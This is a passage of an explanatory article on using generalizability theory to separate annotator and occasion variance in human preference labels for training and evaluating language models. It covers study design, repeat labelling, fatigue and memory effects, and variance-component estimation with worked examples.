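# Separating annotator and occasion variance in the reliability of human preference labels

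## Preference labels, annotators, occasions and what reliability means

Human preference labels are judgements that people make about the output of AI systems, most often about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies and researchers use them to train and compare language models. The people who give the labels are called annotators, and each thing they label is called an item. An item is usually a prompt with two responses, but sometimes it is a single response that annotators score on its own.

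Preference labels take different forms. In the simplest, an annotator picks response A or response B. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Annotators for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) judged images both in pairs (A wins, tie, B wins) and one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. It is easier to turn such scores into choices, by letting the image with the higher score win the pair, than to turn choices into scores.

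Training on these labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Position*: annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to earn a high reward. The reward is a single number for each response, and the reward model's training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one. Where annotators split, developers commonly train on the majority label, or drop or downweight the item, so the finished reward no longer shows that annotators disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this approach assumes combining the labels recovers a true signal, which is reasonable if annotators differ mostly by random error but much less so if they want different things.

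Researchers also use labels to rank systems, sometimes with very few annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that various language models had produced for 290 sentences, and Gemma-3-27B ranked first. Leaving out one annotator put Claude-3-Haiku first, and leaving out another put Mistral-Large first. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, report that evaluations usually collect three to five labels per item and typically lack the persistent identifiers that would show which labels came from the same person.

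### What agreement between annotators leaves open

The usual check on label quality is between-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, is a typical case. More than one annotator labelled 154 of its pairs, and the annotators agreed on 59.1% of them. The paper uses this rate as its "baseline for human noise".

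"Noise" may be the wrong word, though. Two annotators can differ because they hold different views and would hold them again next week. They can also differ because one of them was undecided and happened to land on the other side that day. Take one item, two annotators, and two occasions (an occasion is one separate time at which an annotator labels an item):

| | Annotator 1, Monday | Annotator 1, Thursday | Annotator 2, Monday | Annotator 2, Thursday |
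|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement | A | A | B | B |
| Inconsistency | A | B | B | A |

If a study stopped on Monday, its records for both rows would be the same, with one annotator choosing A and the other choosing B. Thursday's labels are needed to distinguish annotators who disagree with each other from annotators who change their own answers.

Real annotators mostly fall between these extremes, so their inconsistency affects how often they agree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference, which can still be worth training on. Suppose two annotators share this same preference. They give the same label when both choose A (0.75 × 0.75) or both choose B (0.25 × 0.25), which happens 62.5% of the time. Each annotator's self-agreement, the rate at which they repeat their own label on another occasion,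 is also 62.5%. Now suppose instead that two annotators always repeat their own labels but disagree with each other on 37.5% of items. Between-annotator agreement is again 62.5%, but self-agreement is 100%. An agreement figure like 59.1% could therefore come equally from consistent annotators with different preferences or from annotators who share a weak preference.

Some indirect evidence of indecision comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how annotators read the two responses before choosing. It found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice. The paper takes this back-and-forth as a sign of high indecision. That's plausible, but the comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone would have changed their own answer.

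Not everything that lowers agreement is a defect. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. The causes it lists include ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine differences of opinion, and items with several correct options. An uncertain annotator will probably give different labels on different days, while a difference of opinion should persist in a second round of labeling. Labels for an ambiguous item could change or stay the same, depending on whether each annotator settles on one reading of it.

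### Generalizability theory

Educational testing ran into the same problem decades ago. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single, undivided error term. Generalizability theory splits that error by source. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify the first article on the theory as one by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser from 1963. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces it slightly further back, to technical reports of 1960–61 that the three revised into journal articles, each with a different first author. The defining treatment is a later monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), with Nanda as a fourth author. The statistical methods come largely from the analysis of variance, but they are used to estimate how large each source of variation is, rather than to test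 whether an effect is significant.

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish. In most preference labelling the objects are items, but they could also be one person's preferences or competing systems. A facet is a feature of the measurement that could have been different, which here means the annotators and the occasions. An object's universe score, which replaces the classical true score, is the average it would get over all the annotators and occasions that the investigator would accept as interchangeable. A variance component is the part of the label variance due to one source.

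A generalizability (G) study collects labels and estimates the variance components. A decision (D) study uses those components, without collecting new labels, to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers or arrangements of annotators and occasions.

In Brennan's example, an investigator wants to measure how well students write. Students are the object of measurement, and the facets are essay prompts and graders. Her G study estimates the variance between students at 0.25. The largest source of error, at 0.15, is variation in which prompts each student does better on. In a D study with three prompts and two graders per student, the error falls to 0.09 if she only wants to rank the students, and to 0.12 if she cares about the actual level of each student's score.

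The relative error is 0.09 and the absolute error is 0.12. Relative error includes only effects that can change the order of the students. Absolute error also includes effects that shift all their scores together, such as a hard prompt that every student answers. Dividing the variance between students by the sum of that variance and the error gives a reliability of 0.74 for ranking students and 0.68 for measuring their score levels.

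A facet is random when its conditions stand in for a larger set, and fixed when the investigator cares only about those conditions. If the investigator in Brennan's example decides that only her three prompts matter, a student's particular strength on them stops being error and becomes part of what she is measuring. Reliability for ranking rises from 0.74 to 0.88 because her claim now covers only those prompts, with the same essays and grading. The same decision applies to the annotators who produce preference labels. Their stable disagreements are error when they are a sample used to estimate what a wider public prefers, but if the aim is to learn what one particular annotator prefers, that annotator's stable departures from the average are signal.

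Designs also differ in who labels what. In a crossed design, every annotator labels every item, on every occasion if occasions are crossed too. In a nested design, each item has its own annotators, and each annotator has their own occasions. Crossed designs generally make better G studies, according to NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the US measurement council, but they are expensive when there are thousands of items. Large labelling projects often give each item to a few people from a big pool, which is closer to nesting and means that not all sources of variance can be separated.

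### The nested model and the reliability of a single label

For items with their own annotators, and annotators with their own occasions, the model is:

label = mean + item effect + annotator-within-item effect + occasion-within-annotator effect

or, in symbols, with the colon read as "within":

X(i,a,o) = μ + ν(i) + ν(a:i) + ν(o:a:i)

The term μ is the mean of all labels. The item effect ν(i) is the item's average over annotators and occasions minus μ. The annotator effect ν(a:i) is the average label this annotator would give the item in the long run minus the item's average. The occasion effect ν(o:a:i) is today's label minus that long-run average. For example, if responses average 3.2 on a five-point scale, this response averages 0.6 higher, this annotator usually rates it 0.5 below its average, and today they rate it 0.7 above their usual rating, then the label is 3.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.7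 = 4.

The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²_i + σ²_a + σ²_o

Item variance, σ²_i, reflects real differences between items. Annotator variance, σ²_a, reflects stable differences between annotators on an item. In this nested form, it combines an annotator's general leniency with their reaction to the specific item. Occasion variance, σ²_o, is the variance between labels that one annotator gives one item at different times. It includes unexplained error, because an accidental click and a change of opinion look the same in the data.

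When annotators are nested within items, so that every item has different annotators, a lenient annotator raises only their own item's score, which can change the items' order. Leniency therefore counts towards relative error as well as absolute error. The two errors are then equal (the NCME module derives this for the simplest nested design), so a single coefficient is enough.

That coefficient is the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in a score that belongs to the object of measurement. It runs from 0 to 1. For one label from one annotator on one occasion, with items as the object, it is:

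Eρ² = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_a + σ²_o)

A value of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance in single labels comes from differences between items, and the other 70% from who gave the label and when. It is also approximately the correlation to expect between labels from two different annotators working on different occasions. Brennan's analysis of correlations between graders explains why the occasions matter. If two graders mark on different occasions, occasion effects mix completely with differences between the graders, and the correlation can't separate them. If they mark on the same occasion, any effect of that occasion that shifts both their marks for a student in the same direction is counted as a real difference between students.

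For plain A-or-B choices, coded 1 and 0, the components translate directly into agreement rates. Assume that an annotator's second label depends on their leaning and not on any memory of the first. Then:

- annotators contradict their own earlier label at a rate of 2σ²_o
- two annotators contradict each other at a rate of 2(σ²_a + σ²_o)

Occasion variance appears in both lines, which generalizes the 62.5% example. The lines also allow a rough reading of the *ReFigBench* figure. Agreement of 59.1% means disagreement of 40.9%, so annotator and occasion variance together come to about 0.20. If A and B won equally often and nobody called a tie, the total variance would be 0.25, leaving about 0.05 for items and a coefficient of around 0.18 for a single label. This is only an illustration, because ties were frequent in that study and 154 pairs is a small sample. Cohen's kappa, which is agreement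 corrected for chance, gives the same number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes kappa as the conventional stand-in for a generalizability coefficient when the verdict is a category.

The 0.18 is the same however much of the 0.20 is annotator variance. That share does affect the prediction for a larger study, because repeat labels from the same annotator average out only the occasion variance, whereas labels from new annotators reduce both kinds of variance.

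### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use terms for the same sources that more readers will know. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges sentencing the same ten defendants. One judge is harsher on average (level noise), the two would rank the ten cases differently (pattern noise), and either might give the same defendant a different sentence on a tired day (occasion noise). In the nested model, annotator variance combines level and pattern noise, and occasion variance includes occasion noise.

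*Two Emojis of Difference* estimates level noise and pattern noise separately. Annotator identity, roughly level noise, accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random sources, and the interaction of item and annotator, roughly pattern noise, accounted for another 22.9%. Differences between the items themselves accounted for 7.3%.

A choice between two responses leaves much less room for level noise than those ratings do, since an annotator can't be generous to both responses at once. The nearest equivalent would be a habit of picking whichever response comes first, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such bias among its annotators as a group (p = 0.593). Individual annotators could still have opposite habits that cancel out. But most of the annotator variance in pairwise choices is probably pattern noise, which comes from people reliably preferring different things.

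Disagreement between annotators may not be noise. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments. His obvious case is two doctors with different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. But two annotators who prefer different answers to a request for advice may both be right about what they prefer.

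## Planning which items are labelled again, by whom and when

To find out whether annotators would choose the same way again, researchers must have some of them label some items a second time. They need to select those annotators and items, and set the delay between labels, before the work starts, because these decisions determine which sources of variance they can separate.

### Crossed, partly crossed and nested designs

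A partly crossed design lies between the fully crossed and fully nested designs. In the simplest version, all annotators label the same items, but each works on their own days. In the table, "item-by-annotator" variance comes from an annotator's reaction to a specific item, beyond their general leniency. The other interactions follow the same pattern, and the residual is the unexplained variance.

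| Design | Who labels what | Components it can separate | What stays merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Every annotator labels every item on the same occasions | Seven: item, annotator, occasion, the three two-way interactions, residual | Three-way interaction with unexplained error |
| Partly crossed | Every annotator labels the same items, each on their own occasions | Five: item, annotator, item-by-annotator, each annotator's shifts between occasions, residual | Shifts common to everyone with one person's shifts; item-by-occasion with residual |
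| Fully nested | Each item has its own annotators, who label it at least twice | Three: item, annotator, occasion | Annotator with item-by-annotator; occasion with all its interactions and the residual |
| Nested, one label each | Each item has its own annotators, who label it once | Two: item, everything else | Annotator with occasion |

In the fully nested design, σ²_a combines leniency with item-specific disagreement, and the two call for different remedies. If some annotators are lenient, researchers can subtract each person's average from their scores, or have the same people score every system in the comparison. Neither step helps when annotators disagree about what makes a response better. Researchers then have to add annotators, define "better" more narrowly, or accept that there is more than one preference to learn. *Two Emojis of Difference* could report the two separately because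 its annotators all rated the same items. A nested study of the same people would have produced one combined figure of roughly 52%.

σ²_o is also a sum, of occasion, item-by-occasion, annotator-by-occasion and residual variance, and its parts need different remedies too. If everyone became stricter after new instructions, an adjustment for the date removes the shift. If one annotator had a bad Friday, that session needs redoing. Only averaging over repeat labels reduces the residual.

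A crossed study can predict the reliability of a nested one, but not the reverse. Brennan's 1992 teaching module for NCME shows this with the same essay-grading example. The crossed study has a student-by-grader variance of 0.04 and a residual of 0.12. A nested study, in which each prompt has its own graders, can estimate only their sum, 0.16.

Nesting can still be the better choice for the main labelling. In Brennan's example, giving each of the three prompts its own pair of graders raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.76 with the same number of gradings, because six people's quirks average out better than two people's. So a project could start with a small crossed study and then send its thousands of remaining items to changing groups of annotators.

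Real projects often don't fit any row of the table. British exam boards, for example, have a sample of answers marked twice or more. The pairs of markers change, and the sampled candidates differ from question to question. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, describe this arrangement as neither fully crossed nor nested. The standard method doesn't apply directly, so they analyse each question as a crossed design with missing marks. Preference data with overlapping groups of annotators can be analysed in a similar way if the records show who gave each label.

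### What one label per annotator hides

With one label from each annotator, we can estimate only the sum of annotator and occasion variance, σ²_a + σ²_o, although the two need different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an annotator without medical knowledge wrongly rejects a claim about vitamin D on both trials. The same person judges a claim about Venus correctly the first time but incorrectly the second, because of tiredness or distraction. Fixing the first error requires an annotator with medical expertise, while fixing the second only requires asking again.

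Even a million preference labels can't separate the effects of occasion from other effects if no annotator saw an item twice. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one": a study with a single condition of a facet can't separate that facet's effects from others. His example is a testing organisation that cites high correlations between graders in many studies, each of which used only one essay prompt. Each study counts a student's skill with its prompt as general writing ability, so averaging the studies doesn't remove the error.

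Brennan's solution is an auxiliary study that includes at least two conditions of the missing facet. This study can be smaller than the main one and still approximately separate the effects. For preference labels, annotators can label a subset of their items again, mixed in with new items so that they don't know which ones they have seen before.

Suppose three annotators label each of 10,000 items, and any two of them contradict each other 36% of the time. For plain A-or-B choices, this rate is twice the sum of the annotator variance σ²_a and the occasion variance σ²_o, so the sum is 0.18. To estimate the two variances separately, two of the annotators on each of 500 randomly chosen items label them again, which adds 1,000 labels, or about 3%, to the original 30,000. If they contradict their own earlier labels 20% of the time, 2σ²_o is 0.20, so σ²_o is 0.10 and σ²_a is 0.08.

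Comparing an annotator's ratings of similar prompts costs less than collecting repeat labels, but it measures something different. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) groups prompts into themes by type of harm. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, it compares the variance of those ratings with the variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings. The paper treats a high ratio as a possible sign that the annotator had no settled view. But prompts within a theme can differ a lot, and an annotator who rates a mild one and a severe one differently may be consistent. Without repeat labels for the same prompt, real differences between prompts can't be separated from occasion variance.

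### Which items to repeat, and how many

Repeating only the items on which annotators disagreed badly distorts estimates of occasion variance. For example, if two annotators each choose A over B with probability 0.95, they rarely disagree, and each repeats their own choice about 90% of the time. But when they do disagree, the one who chose A will switch on the repeat with probability 0.05, and the one who chose B will switch with probability 0.95, which averages to 50%. The average is the same for any probability the two annotators share, so repeating only these items would make even consistent annotators appear to choose at random.

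A random sample avoids the problem. Researchers who want to study contested items can include more of them, as long as they record each item's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The sample should also cover the whole project, because repeating only the first batch would measure annotators when they are least experienced.

The number of repeats determines how precisely annotator and occasion variance can be separated. With 1,000 repeats and a self-contradiction rate of 20%, the 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points, so σ²_o lies between about 0.09 and 0.11. With 100 repeats, the margin is about 8 points, and σ²_o could be between 0.06 and 0.14. If annotator and occasion variance sum to 0.18, either could then be the larger. These margins are calculated as if all repeats were independent, so the real ones will be wider.

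One extra label on many annotator–item pairs is usually a better use of money than several extra labels on a few, because it covers more items and more people, and people differ in consistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences among 25 people who identified techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again. Self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level), averaged 0.442 with a standard deviation of 0.121 across annotators. Experts were more consistent (0.514) than non-experts (0.394). Collecting repeat labels from only the most dependable annotators would therefore underestimate occasion variance in the rest.

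The number of annotators also limits how precisely a study can estimate the variance in leniency, however many items each one labels. If leniency is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is at least √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance, where n is the number of annotators. The standard error is therefore at least 100% of the variance with three annotators and at least 32% with 21.

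### The interval: memory and learning

Two labels given a few minutes apart may agree because the annotator remembers the first one. Suppose annotators copy a remembered answer on 30% of repeats and would otherwise contradict themselves 20% of the time. The observed rate of self-contradiction falls to 14%, which lowers the estimate of σ²_o from 0.10 to 0.07. Agreement between annotators stays the same, so the estimate of annotator variance rises by 0.03, and the study would overstate the stable differences between annotators.

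Waiting longer between labellings weakens annotators' memory of their first labels but gives them more time to change. Markiewicz and colleagues allowed one week for the first 30 texts, two weeks for the main set and one week for the repeats, which puts most pairs of labels two to four weeks apart. On average, annotators kept only 65% of their technique labels, although the total number barely changed (1,821, then 1,816). Some of the changes were systematic. The label "Liking" became 25.2% less common and "Labeling" 46.4% more common, and the most frequent substitution replaced "Liking" with "Labeling". Annotators' average certainty also rose, from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-level scale.

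The researchers interpret this as growing competence, and some evidence supports that. Language models performed slightly better when they learned from the later labels, with the score rising from 0.521 to 0.536 when the prompt contained 30 examples. Yet between-annotator agreement hardly changed (0.319 before, 0.327 after), and the annotators reported a heavier workload and poorer performance in the second round. The organisers also answered questions in a calibration session after the first 30 texts, so practice wasn't the only possible cause of the changes. Much of the change in labels may still be ordinary inconsistency.

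Learning is a problem for a reliability study because it shifts all later labels in a similar way, while the nested model treats occasion effects as independent. If everyone's scores on a five-point scale rise by 0.4 between two rounds, the usual estimate of occasion variance goes up by 0.4²/2, or 0.08, even if no annotator has become less consistent. A nonzero average difference between first and second labels is a sign of this shift. In pairwise data, it may appear as more ties or a growing preference for longer responses. Changing the guidelines has the same effect, so they should ideally stay fixed between a label and its repeat. If they have to change, some items should have both labels before the change or both after it, and others should have one on each side.

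Since none of this establishes a best interval, a reasonable plan is to assign repeats at random to a short gap and a long one, such as one week and four weeks. Fading memory and real changes in judgement would both lower self-agreement after the longer gap, but real changes often shift labels in one direction, which fading memory wouldn't do. If annotators answer repeats much faster than new items in the same session, that can suggest they remember their earlier answers. Speed alone is weak evidence, though, because the annotators in Markiewicz and colleagues' study also got faster on texts they had never seen. A third label for a few items shows whether annotators move steadily away from their first answers or back and forth.

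Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, would avoid a second session. He worries that relabelling invites carelessness and lower standards when annotators are tired. He proposes checking instead whether someone who prefers the first of three texts to the second, and the second to the third, also prefers the first to the third. Random answers pass this test 48% of the time if ties are allowed and 75% of the time if choices are forced, and Amidei considers the method unsuitable for forced choices. It also works poorly for broad questions such as overall quality, because annotators can reasonably use different criteria for different pairs. Many preference labels are answers to such questions. A test within one session also can't detect whether annotators change their minds between days.

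### Fatigue and other shared states

Tiredness can affect an annotator's labels for every item in a session, so 50 repeats from one evening carry less information than 50 from different days. If every session contains n repeats, the equivalent number of independent repeats is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between labels from the same session. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 repeats are equivalent to about 170 independent ones when they come from 20 sessions of 50, and about 710 when they come from 200 sessions of five.

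Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this formula to annotators who share working conditions. With clusters of 200 people and the same ρ, a workforce of 1,000 provides only about 48 independent observations. They also warn of bias. If a fifth of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, and hiring more people into the same conditions does not reduce that shift.

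These numbers are all illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no one has measured ρ among preference annotators, and most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. Still, the argument reveals a weakness in repeat labels, since an annotator who is equally stressed on both occasions may agree with themselves because of the stress. Repeats should therefore fall in different shifts, after different kinds of content. Each annotator should also get their own random item order, so that the same items don't come at the end of a long session for everyone. Signs of a shared state would include drift within sessions, or several annotators changing how they label at the same time.

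Long runs of identical labels are another possible sign. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, which the paper calls "autopilot" behaviour. Labels in the proportions of the final dataset would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems. But agreement also fell over the same period, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

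### Annotators who work side by side

The same study found a striking link between timing and agreement. The researchers grouped tweets by the time between the first and the last of the three labels:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have a "shared annotation context", such as similar energy levels and readings of borderline cases. They recommend completing each batch within a short window and, where possible, having everyone label the same tweets together in real time.

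Kappa rises sharply only when all three annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, which looks more like people working together than an effect of energy or time of day. Either of those effects should make labels within the same hour agree more than labels several hours apart, but kappa is 0.80 in both rows.

That kind of timing is hard to maintain by accident. Typical gaps between labels were roughly 9 to 20 seconds. At 15 seconds a tweet, someone who works 10% faster than a colleague is a minute ahead after 40 tweets. Annotators who started together but worked alone should have left many tweets in the second row, but it has only 120, against 901 in the first. The annotation tool hid the others' labels and the paper describes the work as independent, but it reports no test of whether the annotators talked. Early batches also had shorter time spans and higher agreement, so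 fatigue and falling engagement explain some of the overall decline.

The 0.98 probably shouldn't count as evidence of reliability. When annotators confer, an error they share looks like a property of the item, which inflates item variance and the generalizability coefficient. Real-time group sessions could make this worse by raising agreement without making any individual's judgement more dependable. The same three students could relabel some of those 901 tweets alone as a direct check. If they often contradicted their original answers, the first round had recorded a group decision.

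### Response order and record-keeping

In pairwise labelling, researchers also have to decide whether a repeat shows the two responses in the same order. An annotator might be perfectly consistent except on 10% of items, where they choose whichever response comes first. If every repeat swaps the order, they contradict themselves on that 10%, which adds 0.05 to σ²_o. If every repeat keeps the order, they agree with themselves perfectly and the habit goes undetected. If all annotators also see the same order, a habit they share looks like a real difference between the responses.

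It's better to randomise the order separately each time an item appears. About half the repeats will then be swapped, and the difference in self-agreement between the swapped and unswapped halves gives the size of the position effect. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges with a limited number of human comparisons, notes that paired-comparison models can include order as an extra term. In the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the difference in quality between two options, this looks like:

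log-odds of choosing A = quality of A − quality of B + γz

Here z is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and γ is the strength of the position effect. If A always comes first, z never changes and we can't separate the position effect from the quality of the response.

These checks all depend on information that must be recorded during labelling. The essential fields are a persistent identifier for each annotator, the time of each label, the response order and the guideline version. Session length and an item's place in the session help to detect fatigue. For shared states, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also track how much sensitive material each annotator has recently seen, and when policies or vendors changed. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend repeating a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch to detect drift early. Those items should be flagged in the records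 and excluded from the estimate of occasion variance, because annotators who see them in every batch will start to remember their answers.

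## Estimating the annotator and occasion variance

In relabelled data, two annotators' average scores for an item differ partly because the annotators disagree and partly because neither is perfectly consistent. An estimate of annotator variance therefore has to subtract the variance caused by inconsistency. This calculation is simpler for A-or-B choices than for graded scores.

### Graded scores

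Suppose each of n_i items has its own n_a annotators, and each annotator scores the item on n_o occasions. Analysis of variance condenses the scores into three mean squares:

- MS_o: add up the squared distances between each label and that annotator's average for the item, then divide by n_i·n_a·(n_o − 1)
- MS_a: add up the squared distances between each annotator's average and the item's average, multiply by n_o, then divide by n_i·(n_a − 1)
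- MS_i: add up the squared distances between each item's average and the overall mean, multiply by n_a·n_o, then divide by n_i − 1

The divisors are the degrees of freedom. If the nested model holds, the mean squares have these expected values:

E(MS_o) = σ²_o

E(MS_a) = σ²_o + n_o·σ²_a

E(MS_i) = σ²_o + n_o·σ²_a + n_a·n_o·σ²_i

The middle line shows the overlap. An annotator's average over n_o occasions varies around the item's long-run average with variance σ²_a + σ²_o/n_o, and multiplying by n_o gives σ²_o + n_o·σ²_a. Montana State University's *Nested Designs and Nested Factorial Designs*, a set of course notes, has the same equations for any two-stage nested design with random factors. Putting the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and solving from the top down gives:

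σ²_o = MS_o

σ²_a = (MS_a − MS_o) / n_o

σ²_i = (MS_i − MS_a) / (n_a·n_o)

In a hypothetical study of 100 items, three annotators label each item on two occasions, giving 600 labels. The mean squares are 2.80 for items, 1.00 for annotators and 0.40 for occasions. The estimated variance components are σ²_o = 0.40, σ²_a = (1.00 − 0.40)/2 = 0.30 and σ²_i = (2.80 − 1.00)/6 = 0.30. They sum to 1.00, so a single label has a generalizability coefficient of 0.30. Two labels of an item by the same annotator share both the item and annotator effects, so their correlation is 0.60.

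It's easy to analyse nested data as if they were crossed. In an example from the Montana notes, an engineer measured strain on five machines, each with four parts called heads. The data table numbered the heads 1 to 4 on every machine, and she analysed them as if the same four heads had been on all five, when there were 20 different heads. An analyst could make the same mistake with a label file whose columns are headed "annotator 1", "annotator 2" and "annotator 3" when different people fill those columns for each item. A crossed analysis would then estimate a single leniency for "annotator 1", even though that column might contain labels from a hundred people.

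The equations also depend on the usual assumptions of a variance decomposition, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists for language-model pipelines: repeats are interchangeable, effects are additive, and random effects are independent with a mean of zero. Repeats are not interchangeable under the drift described earlier, where everyone's second scores are higher than their first.

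Projects that ask several questions about each response need separate estimates for each question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on a range of measures. Differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores for sentiment, but only 13% for integrity and 4% for a measure of specificity. Those raters were models, but people may well agree about which response is more accurate and disagree about which is more helpful. A pooled estimate would hide that difference.

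### Unbalanced data

Few labelling projects have the same number of annotators for every item and the same number of labels from every annotator. The University of New Hampshire's *EMS Rules* specifies that the simple rules for expected mean squares apply only to balanced designs. The standard alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variance components that make the observed labels most probable, but it treats the estimated mean as known, which makes the variance estimates slightly too small. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects a sample variance. In a balanced design, REML and the mean squares give the same estimates, provided none of the mean-square estimates is negative.

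NCME's training module fits models by REML with lmer, a function in the R statistics software. For the nested design, the formula would be:

`score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | item:annotator)`

The item term gives σ²_i, the item:annotator term gives σ²_a, and the residual gives σ²_o. If the same people label many items, adding `(1 | annotator)` separates general leniency from item-specific disagreement, and the variances of these two terms sum to σ²_a. Omitting `(1 | annotator)` overstates the certainty of the results, because one harsh annotator affects dozens of items that the model treats as unrelated.

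REML can use all the labels, including those from annotators who never repeated an item. In the earlier plan with 10,000 items and 1,000 repeats, the 30,000 original labels determine σ²_i and the sum σ²_a + σ²_o quite precisely, and the repeats make it possible to separate the two terms in that sum. But no estimation method can make up for selectively missing repeats. If annotators skip the second label on items they found difficult, the remaining repeats will look too consistent.

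### Standard errors and negative estimates

King, in *Variances of Classicial Variance Component Estimators*, works out the uncertainty of these estimates from the distribution of the mean squares. With normally distributed effects, the mean squares are independent, and each has a variance of 2 × (expected value)² / degrees of freedom. In the nested design, the standard error of σ²_a is therefore:

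SE(σ²_a) = (1/n_o) × √(2·MS_a²/df_a + 2·MS_o²/df_o)

The other two follow in the same way. For the invented study, and for a smaller one with the same mean squares but only 20 items, they are:

| Component | Estimate | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, 20 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Item | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Annotator | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Occasion | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The estimate of item variance, σ²_i, is the least certain because it has only 99 degrees of freedom with 100 items and 19 with 20 items, however many labels each item has. With 20 items, its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.61.

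Scores on a five-point scale aren't normally distributed, so a bootstrap is often safer. Researchers draw items at random with replacement, keep all the labels for each item together, re-estimate the components, and repeat this a few thousand times. Drawing individual labels instead would break up the pairs of repeats that identify σ²_o. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, computes its intervals from 2,000 resamples of model–prompt combinations. If a small team labels everything, resampling items doesn't capture the chance that a different team would have disagreed more or less.

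Bootstrap intervals for a generalizability coefficient can be very wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether differences in safety between language models persist across benchmarks and the software built around the models. Its coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The study had 80 combinations of model, benchmark and software, but only five models, and the coefficient was meant to measure how reliably the models could be told apart.

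Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, even though a true variance can't be negative. If the machines in the Montana example were a random sample, their estimated variance would be (11.27 − 18.86)/16, or −0.47. This can happen when the true variance is small. Suppose σ²_a is 0.02 and σ²_o is 0.40. With three annotators per item and two occasions each, the estimate of σ²_a would be negative about 23% of the time with 100 items and 38% of the time with 20.

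The usual practice is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, did this before calculating its coefficients. This is sensible for a single study, but it makes the average of many studies too high because negative estimates no longer offset the overestimates. If MS_a in the invented study were 0.38 instead of 1.00, the mean squares would give σ²_a = −0.01 and σ²_o = 0.40. REML would also set σ²_a to zero, but it would pool the two mean squares, giving σ²_o = 0.392. The difference is trivial here, but it explains why two programs can give different estimates from the same data.

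If a negative estimate is several standard errors below zero, sampling error is unlikely to explain it, and researchers should look for a fault in the data or the design. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter, the usual chi-squared reference distribution is wrong for testing whether a component is zero, because a variance can't be negative. For a test of one component, the standard p-value is about twice as large as it should be.

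### Binary choices

For A-or-B choices, two agreement rates and the overall share of A labels are enough. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, and let:

- π_ia be the chance that annotator a prefers response A on item i, over all the occasions when they might label it
- π_i be the average of π_ia over all the annotators who might have labelled the item
- p be the average of π_i over all items, which is the overall share of labels that favour A

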